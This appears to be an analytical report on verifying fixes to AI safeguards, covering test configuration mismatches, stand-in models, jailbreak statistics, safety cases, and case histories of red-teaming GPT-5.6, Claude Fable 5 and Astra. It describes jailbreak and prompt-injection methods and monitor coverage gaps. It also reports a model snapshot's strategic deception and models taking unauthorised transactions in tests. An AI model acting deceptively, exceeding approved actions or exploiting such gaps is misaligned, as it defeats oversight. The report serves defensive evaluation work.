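Outside tests are harder to interpret when a developer keeps adjusting its safeguards, because the tester may attack one configuration while the public uses another. The test can then produce a false pass, where an attack fails in the test but would work on the released product, or a false failure, where an attack succeeds in the test but the released product would stop it.

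A false pass is usually more dangerous than a false failure, since it gives everyone a reason to stop looking for problems. But false failures can delay a good release, and a developer that has seen several may start to dismiss real findings on the grounds that the tester had the wrong version.

### Layers that developers switch off on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards and is open only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5 ran code of its choice in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, after an average of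 27 turns.

Both results are useful. Trouble starts only when someone takes the first as a description of the public product.

Developers also switch off safeguard layers to find out what each contributes. When Anthropic tested whether the model would agree to malicious coding and computer tasks, it used Mythos 5 because Fable 5's classifiers might have blocked a request before it reached the model. Anthropic wrote that such blocking would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response". The model's own response becomes important if an attacker gets around the classifiers.

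Even a written instruction can change a test result severalfold. OpenAI tested how often its models took actions in simulated workplaces that the user had not approved. A confirmation policy, which users get by default, tells the model when to stop and ask. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but a reader who saw only the first would expect about five times as many unauthorised transactions under the default settings as the test found. OpenAI published and labelled both figures, as developers should when such a difference is deliberate.

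### A stand-in for the real model

Anthropic gave most of the private testers of Fable 5's cyber safeguards a variant of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very similar safeguards, instead of Fable 5 itself. One private tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. Anthropic doesn't specify which model 10a Labs attacked, but SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that it was Opus 4.8.

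Anthropic also used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 in a public bug bounty. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received about 2,000 submissions, about a fiftieth as many, and none succeeded.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it ran the public contest on a stand-in. It may have wanted to avoid giving strangers a powerful unreleased model before it knew whether the safeguards would hold, which would be a good reason.

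The stand-in had the same classifier as Fable 5 but its own probe, which Anthropic trained on Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the two systems as similar but "not identical".

Testing a less capable model can also produce a false pass, because the model may fail at a task even after the attacker has beaten every safeguard. Anthropic guarded against this by choosing tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete.

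Differences in the models' own refusals are harder to correct for. In a separate test of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of requests and Mythos 5 refused 90.25%. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its trained refusals may be slightly weaker than those of Opus 4.8, which stood in for it. Some attacks that failed in the public contest might have got further on the released product. But the gap is small, and the failed submissions on Fable 5 itself are some evidence that the safeguards held there too.

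Trajectory Labs, another private tester, showed how much a safeguard update can matter even when the model stays the same. It developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting the attack to the launch configuration then took five days of work. If the testers had only rerun the old attack and stopped when it failed, they would have wrongly recorded a pass.

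### An earlier checkpoint

Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it, so testers often receive a checkpoint that the developer never releases. In 2025, for example, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It advised against deploying the model, even inside Anthropic.

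In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic attributed most of this to a severe flaw that it had not yet addressed when Apollo ran its tests. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but similar scenarios of its own led it to believe that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use.

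Apollo tested the model's own conduct rather than safeguards against misuse, but both kinds of test have this problem. If Anthropic was right, Apollo's warning was accurate for the snapshot but wrong for the release. Outsiders could not check this independently. The Effective Altruism Forum page *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* includes the complaint that it was strange to get such a warning and not hire Apollo again to test the final model. The complaint seems fair, since Apollo had already built the tests and rerunning them would have taken much less work than building them.

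Testing an early checkpoint can also lead to a false pass. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an obvious flaw can hide subtler ones. Testers may blame a bad result on a flaw they know about when something else caused it. The developer then fixes the known flaw and assumes that this resolved the bad result too.

More recent system cards often indicate roughly how close the tested version was to the released one. OpenAI says Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't list what changed afterwards. For Anthropic's June release, UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for hacking ability but received the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anyone who reads only that "UK AISI tested the model" can't tell which of these configurations a finding describes.

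### Products and accounts with different settings

Astra has a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. When the monitor detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. How much of this protection a customer gets depends on how the customer connects to the model:

| Route to Astra | What the monitor can do |
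|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Follow the whole conversation and pause or end it |
| Responses API, with requests linked together | Follow the whole conversation and pause or end it |
| Responses API, with separate requests that keep no record of earlier ones | Check each request and send an alert, but not connect the requests or pause automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor there |

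OpenAI explains the last row by saying that the Chat Completions API doesn't let Astra reason and use tools at the same time. That limit may well reduce the danger, but a test in Codex that showed the monitor stopping a harmful action would still be a false pass for a company that uses Chat Completions.

The same safeguard can also respond differently in different products. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers detects a restricted topic in the web, desktop or mobile app, the system passes the request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic's main programming interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason, according to Anthropic (2026). If a tester's scoring software counts any useful answer as a successful attack, it might wrongly record a safeguard failure in the app when Opus 4.8 answers a request that Fable 5's safeguards caught.

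Testers don't always know whether what they see will also occur after release. UK AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyber tasks. These summaries briefly describe the model's hidden reasoning to users, and UK AISI meant to use them for monitoring. It warned that the missing summaries could undermine such monitoring if the problem persisted after release, but couldn't tell whether the problem would persist.

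OpenAI tightens the safeguards on accounts it considers risky, and red-teamers behave like risky users. Unless OpenAI exempts the test account, a tester's early attacks could change the safeguards applied to later ones. A fix might then seem to work only because OpenAI's system had flagged the account before the retest. Exempting the account avoids this problem but leaves account enforcement out of the test.

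Testers with approved accounts can make the opposite mistake. Individual members of Daybreak Blue get ordinary access unless they turn on an extra security feature for their accounts. A tester who overlooked this requirement would measure the ordinary safeguards while believing they were the relaxed ones.

### Changes after the release

Even if the released version matches the tested one at launch, the developer may change it within days. Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards meant to keep it from helping other developers build frontier AI. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed how they worked and rewritten the relevant parts of the system card. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post on the card, the original safeguards altered requests and steered the model without telling users. The new ones openly pass the request to an Opus model.

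The hidden version would have been hard to test even while it was in use, because a tester who got a poor answer would have had trouble telling whether a safeguard had interfered or the model had done badly on its own.

Anthropic warns that it updates system prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models. It describes its results for Fable 5 on harmful requests as a snapshot from early June, and it later updated the model's classifiers again while Fable 5 was temporarily withdrawn. UK AISI had tested the actual launch version, but its findings describe safeguards that Anthropic has since changed.

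Sometimes the developer changes its policy about what to block. Fable 5's safeguards blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic allowed these searches in Fable 5.1 and in Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards otherwise match Fable 5's. If a tester reused the old list of prohibited requests on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, the model would help with some of them, and the tester might mistakenly report a broken safeguard even though the safeguard was working as Anthropic now intends.

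### Developers misconfigure their own tests

Outside testers depend on developers to set up the right version, and developers can get this wrong even when testing their own models. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations", 19 days after publishing the original scores. It doesn't say what the misconfiguration was.

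The error was probably small. Vellum, a company that wrote about the launch, reported Astra's score on the professional version of the test as 63.4, and the score in OpenAI's card is now 64.7. Vellum's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol matches the one in the card, so Vellum probably took both numbers from OpenAI's original results. If so, the misconfiguration lowered Astra's score by 1.3 points, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to inflate it.

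The HealthBench error is relevant here, even though the benchmark is unrelated to cyber safeguards. OpenAI had full access to the model, the test and the settings, and still published wrong numbers. An outside tester with a few days and limited access to the system is less likely to notice such an error.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes in its records. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected charts labeled "Mythos" that should have been labeled "Fable". The names distinguish the version with extra safeguards from the version without them, so the labels were for the wrong version. Two weeks later, Anthropic corrected its account of another test, BenchCAD, which had described a grading change that the company hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests.

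A mismatch does little harm if someone spots it and repeats the test, so the worst ones are those that nobody notices. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then discovered that the copy lacked some of the public version's security protections, so this result alone would have overstated what Astra had achieved. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. UK AISI also knew that something was wrong with the version of GPT-5.5 it had received for checking OpenAI's fix, so it reached no verdict.

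### How much a pass is worth when the version is uncertain

A hypothetical example can show how much an unnoticed mismatch matters. Suppose that before testing, a fix has a 70% chance of working. The test passes every working fix and wrongly passes 10% of broken ones.

If the tester certainly has the released configuration, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the fix works after a pass:

0.70 × 1 ÷ (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.70 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 96%

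Now suppose that there is only an even chance that the tested configuration was the released one. Suppose also that a mismatched version passes 73% of the time, whether or not the released fix works. A working fix then passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.865. A broken fix passes with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.415. The same pass is now worth less:

0.70 × 0.865 ÷ (0.70 × 0.865 + 0.30 × 0.415) = 0.6055 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 83%

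It may help to picture 2,000 fixes, of which 1,400 work and 600 don't:

| | Certainly the released version | Even chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Working fixes that pass | 1,400 | 1,211 |
| Broken fixes that pass | 60 | 249 |
| Chance that a fix works after a pass | 1,400 ÷ 1,460 ≈ 96% | 1,211 ÷ 1,460 ≈ 83% |
| Working fixes that fail | 0 | 189 |
| Broken fixes that fail | 540 | 351 |
| Chance that a fix works after a failure | 0 ÷ 540 = 0% | 189 ÷ 540 = 35% |

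Both columns have the same number of passes because the example sets the mismatched version's pass rate at 73%, the overall rate for the released version. The tester therefore can't detect the problem from the pass rate, even though four times as many broken fixes get through. Failures also become much less informative. A failure on the right version proves that the fix is broken, but if there is an even chance of a mismatch, a fix that fails the test still has a 35% chance of working.

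The example is pessimistic in treating a mismatched test as worthless. A close stand-in, such as Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's classifier, gives a tester some information about the released product. How much a result reveals also depends on the direction of the mismatch. If the mismatched version lacked an important layer and therefore always failed, any pass would have to come from the released version. The chance that the fix worked would then be the full 96% after a pass, but still 55% after a failure. If the mismatched version blocked so much that it always passed, a failure would prove that the fix was broken, but a pass would leave only an 81% chance that it worked.

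The calculation also shows that when the version is this uncertain, proof of which configuration the developer supplied would strengthen the result more than better attacks would. In the case where a mismatched version passes 73% of the time, assume an even chance of a mismatch. If the testers improved their attacks until they caught every broken fix in the released version, a pass would mean about an 85% chance that the released fix works, barely more than before. If they kept the original test but raised the chance of having the right version from 50% to 90%, that figure would be about 93%.

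## What evidence would show that a fix works?

Knowing that the tester had the right version doesn't settle whether a fix works. When people say that someone has verified a fix, they may mean any of five claims, and each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| The tested configuration is the released one | Compare the two configurations, component by component |
| The reported attack now fails | Replay test: run the same attack on the changed system |
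| Close variants of the attack fail | Run altered versions of the attack that the developer hasn't seen |
| New attacks are much harder to find | Fresh search: skilled testers look for any attack that works and record the time they spend |
| Legitimate use still works | Run harmless requests before and after the change |

A fix can work in some respects and fail in others. A developer could pass a replay test by blocking one phrase from the reported attack, but a slightly reworded attack would still work. Blocking every message about computer security would stop the attacks but make the product useless to defenders. When OpenAI reported in April that UK AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final configuration, it didn't say whether the institute had planned a replay test, a search for new attacks or both.

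### Replaying the reported attack

OpenAI published clear before-and-after figures for one attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, the universal jailbreak that barely reduced the model's performance on CyberGym. The automated search that found it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years of work for a single chip. The full results also show how the attack fared against the safeguards:

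| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The run with blocking switched off is a useful control because it shows that the safeguards, not the jailbreak itself, caused the drop to 10.0% and then to 0%. The initial safeguards already stopped most of the attack, but it still solved about one in eight of the tasks it could solve with blocking off.

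OpenAI says that the success rate dropped to 0% "for this attack". The attack's earlier success had informed the mitigations, so OpenAI was testing the fix against the attack it was designed to stop. To measure how well the new safeguards resist other attacks, OpenAI would have to search again with a similar budget and report the success rate of the best attack it found. It gives no such figure with these results.

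A replay test is still worth doing because it is easy to run and can prove that a fix has failed. If the reported attack still works on the released configuration, nobody needs to run the harder tests.

### Trying close variants

According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), developers tend to patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, but the underlying trick often still works in a new form. The FAR.AI team therefore rewrote tricks from public sources and combined them into new attacks. Each attack had a core strategy, such as presenting the model with a fictitious technical document that has gaps to fill, and the team could add a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question.

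Testers could check a fix by keeping the core strategy of the reported attack and changing everything around it. If only the original attack fails, the developer has probably blocked its wording and left the weakness in place. The testers should also withhold some variants from the developer. If the developer trains its classifiers on all of them, the testers can no longer tell whether the fix works on variants the classifiers haven't seen.

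A system can also pass a variant test for a bad reason. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, first plain and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreak versions.

One possible explanation is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would resist variants that resemble the original attack but might comply with one that looks different. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak format. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the format rather than the danger.

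### Checking legitimate use

Every retest should include harmless requests because, as Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". The most informative ones are close to what the fix is meant to block. For a cyber safeguard, these include requests to debug a program or explain a published flaw. Testers should run the same requests on the old and new versions, since a 5% refusal rate could be an improvement or a serious setback, depending on the old version's rate. OpenAI published no such comparison alongside the drop to 0%.

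### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to break a repaired system and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of getting through, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

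If testers try 100 times to get past the safeguards and never succeed, they can be 95% confident that the safeguards fail less than about 3% of the time. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of trials when none has succeeded.

If a safeguard fails 3% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1%, testers would need to make about 3,000 attempts without a successful attack.

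The limit also holds only if the testers recognise every success. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements on 600 responses and found that the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If a grader misses successes at that rate, the limit after 100 recorded failures is about 3.9% instead of 3%.

For a fresh search, time is usually a better measure than the number of attempts. Suppose testers spend 60 hours looking for a jailbreak and find none. If they would find jailbreaks at a constant rate, with a mean time to discovery of *m* hours, the chance of finding none in 60 hours is *e*^(−60/*m*). Setting this to 5% gives:

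*m* = 60 ÷ −ln(0.05) ≈ 60 ÷ 3 = 20 hours

So they can be 95% confident that the mean time to discovery is at least about 20 hours.

The time taken to find one attack is a poor measure of how hard a system is to break, because the testers may have been lucky. UK AISI needed six hours to develop its attack on GPT-5.5. Even if it had then spent 60 hours on the repaired version without success, the fix might have changed nothing. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, a second search of an equally vulnerable system will take at least ten times as long as the first about once in eleven tries. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, UK AISI would have needed 114 hours without a discovery. Several rounds of testing on each version would give a much firmer comparison.

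### Why adaptive attackers break the assumptions

The 3% limit holds only if the 100 attempts are independent, and real attempts often resemble each other. Suppose the testers had only ten ideas and reworded each one ten times. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 100 attempts amount to only ten independent ones, and the limit rises to about 26%.

Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 18 of them were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 combinations, and 231 of those were. A tester who tried only 100 of the random combinations would have had about a 16% chance of finding no universal jailbreak, and could then have correctly reported a rate below 3% for random combinations, even though nearly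 half of the expert's worked.

The expert chose all 500 attacks in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker watches how the system responds and revises the attack, which is usually more effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

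*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several defences that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time once the attacker could adapt.

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its tests because they cost too much to run at that scale. It found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol with any of its 1,500 combinations, although UK AISI had found several in the same model before launch. The results don't contradict each other, because UK AISI could see classifier labels and the wording of the policy, and it attacked earlier versions of the safeguards. But FAR.AI's result can't rule out the kind of attack that UK AISI develops.

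FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's public API in the week of 29 June, two months after UK AISI's failed check, and again found no universal jailbreak. This is outside evidence about the released product, and it suggests that common attacks no longer work well. But FAR.AI doesn't report trying UK AISI's attack, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the weakness that attack exploited.

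Adaptive attackers also undermine the 20-hour estimate, because they don't make discoveries at a constant rate. Testers may find nothing while they learn how a system works and then break it quickly. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt its attack to Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards. If it had stopped after four, it would have recorded no discovery. New techniques can also change the rate. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its introduction could suddenly have made an estimate based on older methods far too high.

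Automated searches for attacks sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and reports testing it with an automated attacker. The attacker got no useful feedback, so it couldn't improve its attempts. *RAISED* does not count this as a success, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

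Testers can run the same search for ways around the safeguards on both the old version and the fixed one. If they break the old version in a few hours but can't break the fixed one in a few weeks, the fix probably made the difference. If they can't break either version, they have learned little about the fix.

### UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

Even a well-run fresh search produces only a number of hours, and someone has to decide whether it is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, gives developers five steps for reaching that decision:

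1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards that will do this.
3. Gather and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can make old evidence obsolete.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards.

The institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in letting them review the final justification and in publishing a redacted version.

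Stating the requirement first would especially help with fixes, because an outsider can't test the claim that "the safeguards now work" without knowing whether they are meant to stop a bored teenager or a well-funded criminal group. However, the principles don't specify how many hours of resistance would be enough, so two developers could follow all five steps and set very different standards.

The institute said in 2025 that it expected to update its guidance. Its blog had listed no revised version of the principles by late October 2026, although a post that month discussed technical best practice for frontier developers more generally.

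*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes more specific recommendations. It recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration, not just once per model. The reports should cover how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, how often the safeguards block harmless prompts, and how the company reassesses them after a new finding. These recommendations are for biological misuse, but the same information would have answered most of the questions about GPT-5.5's cyber fix.

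### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, including staff of UK AISI, wrote one for a hypothetical developer.

In the example, red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests. The developer plots how many requests each person gets fulfilled against the time they spend evading the safeguards. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds a time penalty, because a real ban would interrupt their search. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by testing how hard it is to get a new account.

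The developer then estimates how much the safeguards slow a real attacker down. Let *r* be the number of requests the attacker needs, *Q* the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the days they spend evading the safeguards. The model assumes that an attacker reaches the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but later:

*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*)

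Suppose an attacker needs 200 requests and would make ten a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the old safeguards adds one day, the attacker finishes on day 21. If a fix raises the added time to 40 days, the attacker finishes on day 60, and many attackers will give up before then. The developer combines this delay with estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

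This approach measures a fix by how much time it adds for an attacker, which is more useful than a pass or fail. The tested and released configurations also don't have to match exactly. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the tested safeguards be "a conservative proxy" for the deployed ones, meaning that the test shouldn't make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If an attack fails on a version known to be weaker than the product, the result is still evidence that the fix works.

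The weak point of a safety case is its inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would keep trying, and there is little data on either. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A safety case at least makes these guesses visible, so critics can dispute particular numbers.

### If every system can be jailbroken, why verify fixes?

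Testers, including UK AISI, keep breaking even the best safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that attackers given ten tries at a prompt injection succeeded about half the time. If a verified fix had to make a system unbreakable, no fix would qualify.

But attackers have limited time and money, and some systems take much more of both to break than others. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their tools would spend about $206 to find a universal cyber jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and at least $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol, for which they found none. These figures cover only fixed attacks, and a skilled adaptive attacker might spend less. Still, a gap this large would matter to a criminal choosing between models, and a developer that raised the cost from the lower figure to the higher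 one would have made an improvement worth verifying.

A retest should record how many hours a jailbreak took to develop, which attempts the monitors flagged, and when the developer would have stepped in. If two jailbreaks each take six hours, one that triggers no alerts is more dangerous than one that triggers fifty, because the second attacker would probably lose the account.

Noticing an attack helps only if the developer can respond in time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit, because the attackers they modelled needed weeks or months to do serious harm. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would have acted in time.

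The sceptics have a stronger case where harm comes quickly. Clymer and colleagues say their approach probably wouldn't work for threats that unfold faster than a developer can update its safeguards, and they leave these as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may unfold this quickly. The hours needed to find a jailbreak from scratch also stop offering protection once someone publishes a universal one. Safety then depends on how quickly the developer detects and blocks it. Testers could measure this by using a new attack on the live product and timing the response.

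## Have outside testers confirmed fixes in later releases?

Outside testers have mostly not confirmed fixes in later releases. Between June and September 2026, outsiders attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the developers kept changing those safeguards as testers found weaknesses. UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6 again after OpenAI's repairs and broke its safeguards each time, but OpenAI reports no outside test of the final repair. Fable 5 is the only release for which the developer reported that an outside body had tested the latest fix, and Anthropic gave that report in a single sentence.

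| Release | Outside tester | What the tester attacked | Reported result | Outside check of the latest fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AISI | Successive versions | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Four private firms | An interface that mirrors the product | An unstated number of findings, all mitigated | None reported |
| Fable 5 (June) | UK AISI | The final launch version | A cyber jailbreak within hours | None mentioned when the model returned |
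| Fable 5 (return in July) | CAISI | Safeguards from before and after the fix | Both "extraordinarily strong" | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Astra (September) | Four private firms | A testing interface | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | None reported for jailbreaks that OpenAI found itself |
| Astra (September) | SecureBio | "A safeguard configuration" | 82.9% of harmful biology requests refused | Not a test of a fix |

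UK AISI publishes many of its own findings, including posts on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities and Astra's conduct. But as of late November 2026, no title or summary on its blog announced a test of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 or Astra, and its separate list of red-team research included no such test either. The closest match was a July post about attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. The public therefore knows AISI's findings on these safeguards from the developers and the press.

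### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and attacking again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to the launch. Some worked in long agentic tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

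In every round after the first, UK AISI searched a repaired system for new attacks, which no one reported doing for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were. If there were three, UK AISI would have attacked the system again after the first and second repairs and found another attack that worked each time. OpenAI would then have released the third repair without another round. However many rounds there are, outsiders don't test the last repair before release unless the developer delays the release for that test.

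OpenAI describes that last repair cautiously, saying it "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI had reported. This wording doesn't establish that the mitigation succeeded, whereas OpenAI says that all the findings from the four private firms "were mitigated before launch". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but OpenAI could easily have said that UK AISI's attacks no longer worked, using wording from the previous section of the same card.

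OpenAI also says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. So it probably replayed UK AISI's attacks on the repaired system, but it doesn't give results or say whether UK AISI took part. It does report that UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, which implies fairly directly that UK AISI didn't think the underlying weakness was gone.

The private firms worked for more than a month on an interface built to mirror the product. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as attacks that produced prohibited output on several examples. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as the findings came in, so the firms may well have tested repaired versions. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks the firms found, how serious these were, or whether any firm retried its earlier attacks on the launch configuration.

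The two campaigns show that "all findings mitigated" is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. OpenAI could make that claim about the findings of four experienced firms while a fifth tester was predicting more jailbreaks of the kind it had already found.

It is hard to tell from this record whether the safeguards had improved since April. UK AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5 and "often" took hours to break GPT-5.6, which doesn't suggest much progress. But UK AISI saw the classifiers' labels and the policy's wording while attacking GPT-5.6, and by then its testers had more experience with OpenAI's systems. If it had less access in April, the similar times could hide a real improvement. In 2025, OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the company's biological safeguards "substantially strengthened", but the GPT-5.6 card includes no such judgement.

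Less skilled attackers probably faced a higher barrier, since FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known tricks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. The safeguards seem to have been good enough to stop standard attacks, but not a specialist team with inside information.

The July repairs still matter because GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September, use what OpenAI calls "the same set of safeguards" as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. UK AISI's results don't apply exactly to the new models, since refusal training and activation classifiers differ from model to model. On a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, with the other safeguards off, GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0%. OpenAI reports no outside test of the safeguards on either new model. In July it promised that UK AISI would do more testing of GPT-5.6, but the September card gives no results from that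 testing.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

UK AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5, whereas most private testers had a stand-in model or an earlier version of the safeguards. Its result is therefore better evidence of how the public release performed. SC Media reports that within a few hours, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the approach to multi-step malicious tasks.

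Anthropic's own summary sounds better than this. Anthropic (2026) concluded from all the testing that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported the company's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wrote that still nobody had found one.

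These statements are compatible only if UK AISI's attack wasn't universal. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. An attack that covers both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, first in single questions and then in longer tasks, comes fairly close to meeting that definition. Whether it falls short depends on how many kinds of harmful request it worked on. Anthropic doesn't discuss the attack in the June post.

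The two days are some evidence in Anthropic's favour. UK AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 worked in multi-turn agentic settings, so Fable 5 seems to have resisted attack for longer in this more dangerous kind of use. The comparison is rough, because the teams may have differed in size and access.

### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. By Friday the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards, and it put export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

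On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked this. Nobody disputes that they failed to, but there is disagreement about how much it mattered.

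### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When it ran the examples from Amazon's report on other models, several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

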